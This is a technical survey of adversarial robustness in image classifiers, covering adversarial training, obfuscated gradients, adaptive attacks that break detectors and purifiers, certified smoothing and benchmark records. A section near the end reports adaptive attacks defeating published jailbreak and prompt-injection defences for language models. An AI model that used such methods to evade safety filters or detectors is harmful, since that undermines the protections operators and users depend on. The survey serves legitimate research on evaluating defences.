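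Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved that this conflict can be unavoidable. In their task, one strong feature matches the label with probability p, and many weak features have means of +η or −η, depending on the class. An attacker with a budget of at least 2η can make the weak features of one class look exactly like those of the other. Any classifier with a clean error rate of r then has a robust accuracy of at most r × p/(1 − p). With p = 0.95, a classifier that is 99% accurate on clean data can be at most 19% accurate under attack. More training data doesn't help, because the limit comes from the task itself.

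The theorem shows that a trade-off can exist, but not that it must exist for photographs. It assumes a task in which no classifier is both robust and very accurate, whereas people may be both on everyday images. Tsipras and colleagues answer that models may still get their accuracy from fragile features, and would lose some of it when adversarial training stops them from using those features. Two experiments provide decent evidence for this. On MNIST, Tsipras and colleagues found that an ordinary linear classifier used even pixels weakly correlated with the label, while an adversarially trained one gave no weight to pixels below a certain correlation. The mislabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues also showed that deep networks can learn a good deal from fragile features alone.

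The effect of adversarial training on accuracy depends on the amount of data. When Tsipras and colleagues had few training images, it improved clean accuracy, especially on MNIST, presumably because the altered images acted as extra data. As the training set grew, it began to lower clean accuracy instead. Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang showed in *Why Adversarial Training Can Hurt Robust Accuracy* (2023) that with little data and alterations large enough to see, the method can even lower robust accuracy.

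The linear case also shows why the model should not train for too long between attacks. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2022) studies a version in which the model trains to completion on each round of altered data before the attacker responds. In the example above, the first attack moves the weak features' means to −0.011, so the retrained model gives them negative weights. The attacker then reverses direction and moves the means to 0.051, and the next model gives them positive weights again. The paper proves that this process may never settle, although the exact solution of the min-max problem gives such features no weight. Real training changes the weights only a little between attacks, which should make the swings smaller.

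### Variants and the problems they solve

**Choosing the trade-off.** The standard objective gives a developer no direct way to decide how much clean accuracy to give up for robustness. TRADES, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2019, adds a setting β for this purpose. It minimises

L(θ, x, y) + β · max_δ KL(p(x) ‖ p(x + δ)),

where p(x) is the model's list of class probabilities and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two such lists are. The first term rewards correct answers on clean images, and the second rewards answers that stay the same under attack.

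Suppose one model gives the correct class in a two-class problem a probability of 90% on a clean image and 60% on the altered one, while another gives it 70% on both. The first model has a clean loss of 0.11 and a divergence of 0.23. The second has a clean loss of 0.36 and no divergence. The first model's total loss is slightly lower when β = 1 (0.33 against 0.36) but much higher when β = 5 (1.24 against 0.36), so a high β favours models whose predictions change less when the image is altered, even if they are less confident on clean images.

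*Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) compared TRADES with ordinary PGD training on CIFAR-10, using a trade-off setting of 5. TRADES lost about two points of clean accuracy and gained about one point against ten-step PGD, but did one point worse against the stronger APGD attack. The gain at that setting is too small to support much of a conclusion.

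Training with FGSM needs only one attack step, so it takes about twice as much computation as ordinary training instead of eight times as much. But robustness can collapse suddenly, which researchers call catastrophic overfitting. In Mądry and colleagues' experiments, an FGSM-trained network classified 95.1% of FGSM examples correctly but 0.0% of PGD examples. Its accuracy on clean images was only 90.3%, apparently because the one-step alterations had become so predictable that they revealed the label. In Robey and colleagues' tests, an FGSM-trained network's accuracy against PGD fell from 42.6% at its best point, partway through training, to 1.5% by the end.

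With small budgets, the loss is often close enough to linear for a one-step attack to work well. For larger budgets, the survey *Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes ways to choose a better starting point. For example, the program can save the alteration it found for an image in one epoch and continue from it in the next, so the search builds up over many epochs with only one step in each. A developer who trains with one-step attacks should regularly test the model against many-step attacks.

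Multi-step training has a milder problem. Robust accuracy on new images tends to peak shortly after the first cut in the learning rate (the size of the weight updates) and then decline, while robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising. Robey and colleagues measured a fall from 46.7% to 39.9% against ten-step PGD. Clean accuracy fell by only half a point, so a developer who tracked only clean accuracy would hardly notice the problem. The usual remedy is early stopping, which means keeping the version of the model with the best robust accuracy on a separate set of images. Goodfellow and colleagues did this in 2014, after noticing that the clean error rate had levelled off while the error rate under attack had not.

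Robust models seem to need more training data than ordinary ones, and labelled photographs are expensive, so developers can add unlabelled images or generate new ones. Zhao and colleagues report that images from diffusion models, which make pictures by gradually removing noise, improve the results, and that better diffusion models improve them further. The extra images still need labels, but the inner search doesn't change.

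Ordinary adversarial training seems to work well only against the kind of perturbation used in training. For example, a model trained against small changes to every pixel may fail against large changes to a few. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) addresses this problem. A developer can search for perturbations under several norms, which are different ways of measuring the size of a change, and train on the most damaging one found for each image. With three norms and seven search steps for each, this takes about 22 passes through the model per update, compared with 8 for a single norm.

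**Maximising cross-entropy can give the attacker the wrong goal.** Cross-entropy is high when the right class has a low probability, even if every other class has a lower one. Suppose there are ten classes, and one alteration reduces the right class to 11% and leaves about 9.9% for each of the others. The loss is 2.2, but the model is still right. A second alteration leaves the right class at 49% and raises a wrong class to 51%, which makes the model wrong with a loss of only 0.7. An attack that maximises cross-entropy selects the first alteration, even though only the second causes an error.

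Robey and colleagues therefore use different objectives for the attack and for training the model. For each wrong class j, their BETA attack searches for the alteration that most increases z_j − z_y, the gap between that class's score and the right one, and then keeps the alteration with the largest gap. A positive gap means the model misclassifies the altered image. If the true maximum is zero or below for every class, no adversarial example exists within the budget. The model still trains on cross-entropy, using the images that BETA finds. This makes training a bilevel problem, in which one optimisation is nested inside another with a different goal.

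Training with ten-step BETA almost eliminated the late decline: accuracy against PGD peaked at 45.7% and ended at 45.4%. Robey and colleagues conclude that the wrong objective causes the decline. That is a strong conclusion to draw from one kind of network on CIFAR-10, and their PGD-trained model declined much less when they measured it with APGD, from 44.4% to 42.6%. Early stopping also made PGD training about as robust as BETA. BETA also takes a lot of compute, because it needs nine searches per image for ten classes and would need 999 for a thousand.

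### What the method relies on

All these variants depend on the same four conditions.

The developer has to specify the perturbation set before training, because the inner search covers only that set. *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (Galloway, Tanay and Taylor, 2018) reports that Mądry and colleagues' MNIST model could do worse than an undefended one when testers went slightly beyond its set, whether by rotating the digits by 20° before the attack, adding a constant to every pixel or flipping five random pixels.

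The correct label has to stay the same across the whole set of allowed alterations. Adversarial training gives every altered image its original label, so if an alteration really turns a 3 into a 7, the model learns the wrong label. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who can change every pixel by more than half its range can turn any picture into a plain grey square. Much smaller changes can also cause problems. When Galloway and colleagues used ε = 0.25 to attack a linear model that separates threes from sevens, some of the altered images were ambiguous even to people.

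The inner search must be strong, or the model may learn to defeat the search without becoming robust, as has happened with FGSM training. It must also use little compute, because it runs for every batch. Images suit this search well, since pixel values can change by tiny amounts and one backward pass gives the gradient for all of them. Because words can't be changed this way, some developers alter a language model's embeddings instead.

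Finally, attackers have to stay within the set once the model is in use. Training can't ensure this, and the training loss doesn't show whether they will. A developer can enlarge the set to cover more of what attackers might do, but this makes the search harder and the labels less reliable. For example, a set for handwritten digits can sensibly include small rotations, but if it also includes half turns, some images labelled 6 will look like 9s.

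## How can one tell whether a defence works?

A tester can attack a defended model as hard as possible and measure how often it still answers correctly, or try to prove that no change to the input below a stated size alters its output. Attacks can test almost any defence, but they can only show that it fails. As Athalye, Carlini and Wagner note in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), one successful attack refutes a defence, but its developer would have to show that no attack can succeed. A proof can show this, but so far only for very small changes.

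### When gradients mislead the attacker

Most attacks on image models use the model's gradient to find adversarial examples, so a model can appear robust simply because its gradient is useless for that search. Athalye and colleagues call this problem obfuscated gradients. The adversarial examples still exist, and an attacker can find them by searching another way.

- **Shattered gradients** occur when a step in the model has no usable derivative. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to one of 16 levels. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value as it was, so the gradient is zero and PGD has nothing to follow.
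- **Stochastic gradients** occur when the model adds randomness, because a gradient computed for one random draw may be wrong for the next.
- **Vanishing or exploding gradients** occur when the input passes through a long chain of computations. If each of 50 steps halves the gradient, only about a million-billionth of it reaches the pixels.

An attacker can get round all three. Against the rounding defence, the attacker runs the model with the rounding step in place but computes the gradient as if that step left the image unchanged. This gradient is slightly wrong but still useful, because the rounded image is close to the original. Athalye and colleagues call this method backward pass differentiable approximation. Against randomness, the attacker averages gradients over many random draws. Against long chains, the attacker can sometimes rewrite the problem to search only among images that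 the chain leaves unchanged.

Athalye and colleagues tested nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, whose developers claimed without proof that they were robust to white-box attacks. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Attacks reduced the accuracy of six of these, tested on their own, to between 0% and 9%. The seventh still classified 55% of handwritten digits correctly, because an attack that should in theory have reduced its accuracy to 0% worked imperfectly in practice. The remaining two defences used adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model kept 47% accuracy at ε = 8/255, and the other model kept 15% at about half that ε.

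Some test results suggest that gradients are misleading the attack:

- One-step attacks do better than many-step attacks.
- Black-box attacks do better than white-box attacks.
- Random search finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger budget doesn't raise the success rate.
- An attack with no limit on its changes still fails on some images.

The last of these is a clear sign of a faulty attack, since an attacker who may change everything can replace the whole image. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) argues that some defences obfuscate gradients without showing any of the five signs, and that researchers were therefore wrong to start treating the absence of these signs as evidence that a defence was sound.

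### Attacks designed for one defence

An adaptive attack takes account of how the defence works. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that hardly any developers tested their defences this way in 2017, but about a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. They examined thirteen recent defences from leading conferences and broke all of them, at least in part, using only known techniques. Many developers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own.

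One of the thirteen defences, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. Its developers intended this to make the gradient useless. Tiny changes to the image alter which values survive, so the loss changes abruptly, and the gradient at one point is a poor guide to the loss nearby. Tramèr and colleagues averaged gradients over 20,000 random points near the image at each step of their attack. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from the claimed 50.0% to 0.16%, even though the developers had combined the defence with adversarial training. The defence had apparently made adversarial training worse, because the attack used in training could not find the examples that the model needed to learn from.

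Detectors have fared no better. A detector tries to recognise altered inputs so that the system can reject them instead of having to label them correctly. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts that Carlini and Wagner evaded ten proposed detectors in an early study. An attacker only has to fool the classifier and the detector at the same time.

A defence that catches common attacks can still fail against an attack designed for it. Tramèr and colleagues tested a detector that adds random noise to an image and checks whether the classifier's scores shift unusually far. Common attacks leave traces that it can find. PGD makes the classifier abnormally confident in the wrong label, while attacks that look for the smallest change leave the image so close to a class boundary that noise often pushes it back across. The detector's developers reported that it caught 71.4%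 of attacks. Tramèr and colleagues instead searched for altered images whose scores matched those of an ordinary image from another class, and the detector caught only 17%. When they also averaged over the noise, it caught none, so it flagged altered images less often than unaltered ones.

Such attacks can be quick. *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks* (2020) reports that an attack on another detector took two and a half hours from the first look at the code, and that this was fairly typical.

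Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences. They also stress that breaking a defence does not show that the idea behind it is worthless. Some version of the idea might improve robustness, but the developer would need a much stronger test to show this.

### What a standard test can and cannot do

AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings, so researchers can compare models that different groups tested. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reports that when Croce and Hein originally used it to retest more than 50 defended models, all but one had lower robust accuracy than their developers had claimed, often by more than ten points.

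Because its settings are fixed, AutoAttack is not an adaptive attack. It works well on ordinary adversarially trained classifiers, whose gradients are usually informative, and less well on defences with unusual components. Talluri reports that even TRADES, an ordinary form of adversarial training, obfuscates gradients under some training settings. AutoAttack also measures robustness only for the norm and budget the tester selects. In one benchmark that Talluri describes, researchers tested 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths, and accuracy under the worst attack was below random guessing.

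Testing a defence with attacks can also take a lot of computing time. In *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* (2026), Wang, Luo and colleagues needed 5.4 hours on a modern GPU to run AutoAttack on one large ImageNet model with 1,000 images. They propose a score that needs much less computation, just one gradient per image, and measures how well that gradient lines up with visible structure in the image. The score ranks pairs of models in the same order as attack-based tests about 84% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. This could help an auditor decide which models to test first, but it can't reveal weaknesses that attacks miss, because it was checked against attack-based rankings.

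### Purifying the input

Purification tries to remove the attacker's changes before the image reaches the classifier. DiffPure, the best-known version, adds random noise to the image and then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise step by step. The added noise is meant to drown out the attacker's changes so that the diffusion model rebuilds a natural picture. Purification is attractive to anyone using a large pretrained model because the classifier needs no new training.

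Testers found diffusion-based purification hard to attack. *DiffAttack* (2023) lists three reasons why AutoAttack fails against it: the gradient vanishes or explodes over the many denoising steps, computing the gradient takes a lot of memory, and the purification is highly random. Early tests therefore approximated the gradient. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) questioned whether these approximations were good enough, and *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) reports that the version of AutoAttack made for randomised models was sometimes weaker than the standard one.

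Better tests have steadily lowered estimates of DiffPure's robust accuracy. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Yuezhang and Wei, 2025) collects the earlier estimates, and *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024; final version 2025) adds two more.

| Test of DiffPure on CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | Reported by | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack with approximate gradients | Yuezhang and Wei | 70.64% |
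| PGD with full gradients, averaged over random draws | Yuezhang and Wei | 46.84% |
| Corrected gradients, majority vote of ten purifications | Kassis and colleagues | 39.45% |
| Corrected gradients, failure if any of ten purifications fails | Kassis and colleagues | 17.19% |
| Attacker knows the random numbers in advance | Yuezhang and Wei | 16.8% |

The tests used somewhat different classifiers and settings, and Kassis and colleagues used only 256 images, so small differences in the results mean little. The large differences have two causes.

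A defence can appear to work because the attack used to test it relied on faulty gradients. Kassis and colleagues found errors in earlier attack programs, such as rounding that made the gradient computation use slightly different time steps from the purification. The most extreme case was MimicDiffusion, a newer purifier that generates an image from pure noise and uses the input only to guide the process. Earlier software did not compute gradients through this guidance, so the attack had almost no information about how changing the input would affect the result. With correct gradients and repeated draws, robust accuracy fell from a reported 92.67% to 2.73%, or to 25.78% with a majority vote.

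The second cause is how testers treat randomness. Suppose a purifier fails on an altered image one time in ten. It passes a single test on that image 90% of the time, but ten tests in a row only 35% of the time. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, argue that testing once understates the risk from attackers who can resubmit the same input. This concern is fair for a spam filter, which a sender can try repeatedly, but less so for a system that blocks a user after one failed attempt. Random mistakes alone do not explain the low score, since DiffPure still got 89% of unaltered images right when all ten purifications had to succeed.

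Yuezhang and Wei instead use the same random numbers for the attack and the test. In their experiment, robust accuracy fell from 71.9% to 23.7%. Real attackers usually can't know these numbers, and Athalye and colleagues exclude them from the white-box threat model, so the result is a pessimistic estimate of robustness in use. But it does separate real robustness from difficulty in finding the right gradient. The remaining 23.7% suggests that purification helps somewhat. Purified images were about three times as far from the originals as the attacked images had been, so purification doesn't work by bringing images back towards the originals, as people had supposed. With the randomness fixed, the diffusion model instead shrinks a neighbourhood of similar images to about a quarter of its original radius, which leaves the attacker less room.

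A majority vote over many purified copies of an image protects better against small pixel changes, but it fails against others. Kassis and colleagues used smooth changes spread over neighbouring pixels, limited by a measure of visible similarity instead of a norm. These reduced DiffPure's accuracy to about 3% on CIFAR-10 and 0% on ImageNet, even with voting. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier did no better, at 0.78%, because it had been trained against a different kind of change.

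*TARO* (2026) reports that its purifier remains substantially robust to these smooth changes, while two standard purifiers fall to 0.0%. *NADD* (Nguyen and Ta, 2026) reports a record 44.23% on ImageNet at ε = 4/255 under AutoAttack. An AutoAttack score is weak evidence for a purifier, given what happened to DiffPure, and both results need independent adaptive tests.

### Proving a bound

A proof of robustness doesn't depend on how hard the tester tried to break the defence. The most widely applicable way to obtain one is randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter analysed in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). To classify an image x with a classifier f, this method makes many copies of x, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, runs f on each copy and returns the most common label.

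Suppose f gives a noisy copy the label y with probability p, which is more than one half. An attacker now moves the image by a distance r in some direction. The noisy copies of the new image form the same bell-shaped cloud as before, shifted by r. Since the two clouds overlap, the vote can change only gradually, and it is possible to work out the worst case:

1. For a given p, the attacker does best if f assigns y to the part of the original cloud that lies furthest from the new image. This follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics. The boundary of that region is flat and at right angles to the attacker's direction.
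2. Let Φ(z) be the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the boundary is at distance t from x, the region holds a share Φ(t/σ) of the original cloud. This share must equal p, so t = σΦ⁻¹(p).
3. After the shift, the boundary is only t − r from the centre of the cloud, and the region holds a share Φ((t − r)/σ). This is more than one half as long as r is less than t.

So no change with an ℓ2 size below

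R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can alter the vote. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33 and R is about 1.16.

A guaranteed ℓ2 radius of 1.16 is enough to cover changing one colour value from its minimum to its maximum, but it allows very little change to each value if the attacker alters the whole image. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, dividing 1.16 by √n ≈ 388, where n is the number of colour values, gives a guaranteed ℓ∞ budget of about 0.003, or 0.8/255, which is less than one brightness level. The model may well withstand larger changes, but the proof doesn't show it.

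In practice, nobody knows p exactly, so the program estimates a cautious lower limit from a sample. The guarantee therefore holds with high confidence, not certainty. If all of 1,000 noisy copies get the same label, one can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.993, which gives R ≈ 1.23 for σ = 0.5. If all of 100,000 copies get the same label, R rises only to about 1.91. A larger σ also increases R, but it makes the copies harder to classify, which tends to lower p.

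Ordinary classifiers do badly on such noisy images. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) solved this by training a denoiser and placing it in front of an existing classifier. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) used an off-the-shelf diffusion model as the denoiser, so nothing had to be trained. It certified 71% accuracy on ImageNet at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, meaning that for 71% of the test images the vote was right and provably stayed right within that radius. This was 14 percentage points better than any earlier method and 30 better than *Denoised Smoothing*.

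These are much the same components as in DiffPure, but attacks on purification cannot refute this result, because the proof makes no assumption about f. The guarantee holds even if the denoiser has exploitable flaws or useless gradients, but it covers only small perturbations. A radius of 0.5 guarantees an ℓ∞ budget of only about a third of a brightness level, one twelfth of the 4/255 that researchers commonly use to test ImageNet models. The method also needs many passes through the model for every image, while an adversarially trained classifier needs one.

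Smoothing also works with some foundation models. *Adversarial Robustification via Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) applied it to CLIP, a pretrained model that matches images to descriptions, without using CLIP's training data. This improved the provable robustness of several classifiers built on CLIP while maintaining their accuracy. The main limitation is still the small certified radii. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* argues that they are typically smaller than changes people can't see, and that no current defence combines proofs, practical robustness and reasonable cost.

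Proofs are harder to state for text, which has no obvious measure of distance. A developer can add noise to the embeddings, but the guarantee then concerns distances between vectors, and replacing one word may move a vector further than the certified radius. A developer could instead prove that the output stays the same when an attacker replaces up to three words. But the output should change if one of those words is "not", and a real attacker might rewrite the entire message.

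### Testing defences for language models

Developers of language-model defences therefore depend mostly on attacks to test them, and many have used weak ones. A common test is a fixed list of jailbreaks or planted instructions that worked on earlier models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) instead tested twelve published defences with adaptive attacks. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the developers of most had reported success rates near zero.

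Fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents, succeeded 2% of the time against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to ignore planted instructions, but adaptive attacks succeeded 96% of the time. Circuit Breakers, a training method against jailbreaks, failed in every case on another benchmark. Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of the four detectors and 71% of the time against the other. In one case, the success rate rose from 76% to 95% once the attacker knew how the defence worked.

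These rates show that a determined attacker can break the defences, but they don't measure how much effort that takes. Nasr and colleagues deliberately allowed large amounts of computation. The benchmarks also differ, so the rates can't be used to rank the defences. Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors can still help block unsophisticated attacks.

They explain the failure of the trained defences by comparison with images, where training on a fixed stock of attacks did not generalise to new attacks either. Training that searched for new alterations in every batch did make image models robust, at least against the kind of attack it searched for. This explanation is plausible for Meta SecAlign and Circuit Breakers, but the experiments do not test it directly, since neither model was retrained with a stronger search. One of the twelve results also suggests that a search during training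 is not enough by itself. Data Sentinel's developers trained this detector of planted instructions with a min-max objective, but the attacks still got past it every time. Perhaps its inner search was too weak or covered too few kinds of attack.

Rando, Zhang, Carlini and Tramèr (2025) are more pessimistic in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*. They argue that researchers made slow progress even in defending against small changes to images, which was a clearly defined problem, and that language models pose more difficult problems. These problems are less well defined, because there is no agreed attack budget and people can disagree about whether an answer is harmful. They are also harder to solve, because attackers can write almost anything, and harder to evaluate, because no automatic attack on text is as dependable as PGD is on images. Rando and colleagues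 warn that another decade of research may produce little meaningful progress.

Nasr and colleagues, who include Carlini and Tramèr, provide evidence for much of this. They checked successful attacks by hand because the programs that judge whether an answer is harmful can be fooled. On a selected set of tasks, their automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants in a human competition collectively succeeded every time. The competition had more than 500 participants, so the two efforts were not equal. But their results are also a partial reply, since existing methods were enough to expose twelve defences that had looked sound. They recommend that developers try seriously to break their own defences and make it easy for other people to test them with attacks.

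## How much robustness has adversarial training bought on images, and at what price?

In 2017, the best adversarially trained classifier labelled 44% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly under attack at ε = 8/255. By 2025 the best reported figure was just under 75%, while ordinary classifiers score zero. Adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean images and takes a great deal of computation, and the robustness is much weaker against kinds of change that the training did not include.

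### The record on the standard tests

Most of these results come from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers. Its maintainers test models with AutoAttack. The paper *RobustBench* explains that they also invite results from adaptive attacks, so that developers don't simply tune their defences to AutoAttack. If another attack lowers a model's accuracy further, the leaderboard lists the lower figure as the best known robust accuracy. For example, the model MeanSparse scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would put it first, but 73.10% under an attack adapted to it.

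In April 2026 the top CIFAR-10 entry was still a classifier from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). The table shows how the record developed.

| Year | What was new | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | Ordinary training, for comparison | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| 2017 | PGD training (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.14% | 44.04% |
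| 2019 | TRADES (at a very slightly smaller ε) | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| 2019 | Extra unlabelled photographs | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | Extra photographs and a larger network | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2023 | 50 million images from a better diffusion model | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | 300 million generated images (Bartoldson and colleagues) | 93.68% | 73.71% |

*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still lists the 2024 model first. The leaderboard does not include a 2025 vision transformer from *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, in which Wu, Song and colleagues report 95.76% clean accuracy and just under 75% accuracy under AutoAttack. They ran the test themselves, and their lead over Bartoldson and colleagues is about 125 of the 10,000 test images.

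Most of the progress since 2019 seems to come from more training data. In 2020, one network design reached 57.14% robust accuracy with the standard training images and 65.87% with extra photographs. Wu and colleagues found a larger effect with a transformer. Trained only on CIFAR-10's own images, it scored 56.9% against 40-step PGD and 77.2% on clean images. These scores rose to 73.8% and 94.4% when 90% of the training images were generated. Transformers overfit small datasets easily, so other designs probably gain less. These results support Schmidt and colleagues' claim that robust learning needs more data.

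Harder datasets leave more room for improvement. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten, the leading model on RobustBench has 75.22% clean and 42.66% robust accuracy at the same budget. Wu and colleagues report 82.45% and 44.07%. The best ImageNet result discussed here is 71.0%, but researchers usually test ImageNet models at half the budget, 4/255, so the higher figure does not show that ImageNet is easier than CIFAR-100.

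### Would more computation solve the problem?

Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether CIFAR-10 was still unsolved only because nobody had trained on a large enough scale. They trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million generated images. They also varied the quality of the images by using seven generator settings. From these runs they fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss from the resources used to train it:

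L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E.

The loss is the TRADES loss, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the data grows. E is the loss that would remain if N and D were both infinite. B and E depend on image quality, so better generated images lower both E and the loss at finite N and D.

Training a network with N parameters on D images takes about 7,822 × N × D arithmetic operations. The largest network in the experiment would need about 2.5 × 10²⁰ operations for 100 million images. When the images are good, the formula implies that N and D should increase at about the same rate, so a developer with ten times the computing budget should use roughly three times as many of each.

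The law implied that the previous record holder, with 267 million parameters, was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this by training a 79-million-parameter network on more data with the same amount of computation, and robust accuracy rose from 70.69% to 71.59%. Their record model took more than 10²¹ operations to train.

Further progress looks likely to require far more computation. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance, at about 90% robust accuracy, would take around 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 Nvidia H100 chips. That is up to a billion times the computation used to set the record. The formula predicts that robust accuracy would level off near 90% even with infinite computation and perfect generated images.

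I would not rely too much on these numbers, because they are extrapolated across nine orders of magnitude from one family of networks.

 

Wu and colleagues' transformer beat the record with fewer parameters and lower-quality generated images, which suggests that the resources needed for robustness depend a good deal on the network's design. Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that the field needs better algorithms and architectures because scaling alone is impractical.

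### Attacked images that also fool people

A ceiling below 100% would make sense if some attacked images no longer matched their labels. To test this, three members of Bartoldson's team and GPT-4 labelled the 2,629 attacked test images that the record model had got wrong. On average, the people gave the original label to about 64% of them. If they had labelled the other 7,371 images correctly, their overall accuracy would have been 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling.

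The team classed 727 of the images as invalid because fewer than two of the four labellers chose the original label, and none did so with high confidence. In 39% of these, the attack had made the image look like another class, and most labellers made the same mistake as the network. The rest showed no clear object. Without the invalid images, the record model's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%.

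At ε = 8/255, some permitted changes to CIFAR-10's tiny images apparently make the original label wrong. How often this happens is less certain, because all three labellers worked on the project and they mislabelled more than a tenth of the unaltered images. The 727 invalid images would put the ceiling at about 93%, so the close match with the scaling law may be partly luck.

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, provide evidence that robust models do not classify images much as people do. They searched for images that made two robust ImageNet classifiers disagree confidently, for example with one choosing "lion" and the other "golden retriever", and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each of the four classifiers tested matched people's choices only about half the time.

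That result shows only that none of the four classifiers did much better than the others. Exactly one classifier in each pair can match a person's choice, so the average has to be 50%. In a more informative comparison, Reznik and colleagues tested 17 other robust classifiers that were not used to make the images. Their choices matched people's 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

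### Adversarial training on a billion web images

CIFAR-10 is a small test, and foundation models learn from far larger collections. In 2024, Wang, Li and colleagues, in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, adversarially trained a vision transformer with a billion parameters on DataComp-1B, a collection of about 1.3 billion captioned images from the web. Their method, AdvXL, saves computation by splitting the training into two stages:

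1. In a long first stage, the model sees shrunken images, 84 or 112 pixels across instead of 224, and the attack takes only one or two steps.
2. In a much shorter second stage, the model sees full-size images, and the attack takes three steps.

In a test on a smaller model, shrinking the images to 112 pixels in the first stage cut computation by 75% and lowered clean accuracy by only 2.5 points and robust accuracy by 2.0 points. Without the second stage, accuracy against 20-step PGD was 39.3% instead of 52.5%.

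Web images have captions instead of class labels, so the method uses CLIP's frozen text encoder to embed the captions. The image encoder learns to place each image's embedding close to that of its own caption and far from those of other captions. The attack alters the image to push its embedding away from its own caption and towards the others.

The largest AdvXL model reached 71.0% robust accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack at 4/255, 11.4 points above the previous best. Its clean accuracy was 83.9%, compared with 78.9% for the previous best. It also beat earlier models of its kind by 14.2 points against ℓ2 attacks and 12.9 points against ℓ1 attacks, although it was trained only against ℓ∞ attacks. Training used about 12 times as much computation as the previous best. Wang and colleagues estimate that the same training without their computational savings would have taken about 250 times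 as much.

Larger networks helped mainly when they also had more varied data. In one comparison, moving from the second-largest network to the largest added 0.2 points of robust accuracy on ImageNet's standard 1.3 million training images, but 2.2 points on a collection of 13 million images with longer training. The results showed no sign of levelling off. This is compatible with the ceiling on CIFAR-10, because the perturbations allowed here are smaller and the images larger, so attacks probably change the correct label of fewer images.

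### The cost in clean accuracy

Papers on robust models usually report clean accuracy without an ordinary model's score for comparison. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) provides this comparison for 186 models from RobustBench. For about half of them, it uses a published score for an ordinary model of exactly the same design, and for nearly all the others, it uses a related design. The middle columns below use only the exact matches.

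| Test | Exact matches | Mean loss against the same design | Mean loss of all models against the best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 41 | 7.9 points | 12.0 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 9 | 4.0 points | 7.7 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 10 | 14.0 points | 29.5 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 8.5 points | 17.9 points |

The ordinary model is right about 96% of the time, so a loss of 7.9 points in accuracy roughly triples the number of errors. At least part of that loss comes from giving up fragile features.

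These averages include many old models. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models have a mean clean accuracy of 93.65%, compared with 87.49% for all 98, so newer methods have considerably reduced the loss of clean accuracy. However, many robust models trained on millions of extra images that ordinary models of the same design generally did not use. The ordinary models might score higher with the same data, so the comparison may understate how much adversarial training reduces clean accuracy. Even AdvXL's 83.9% is well below the 91.0% of the best ordinary ImageNet model.

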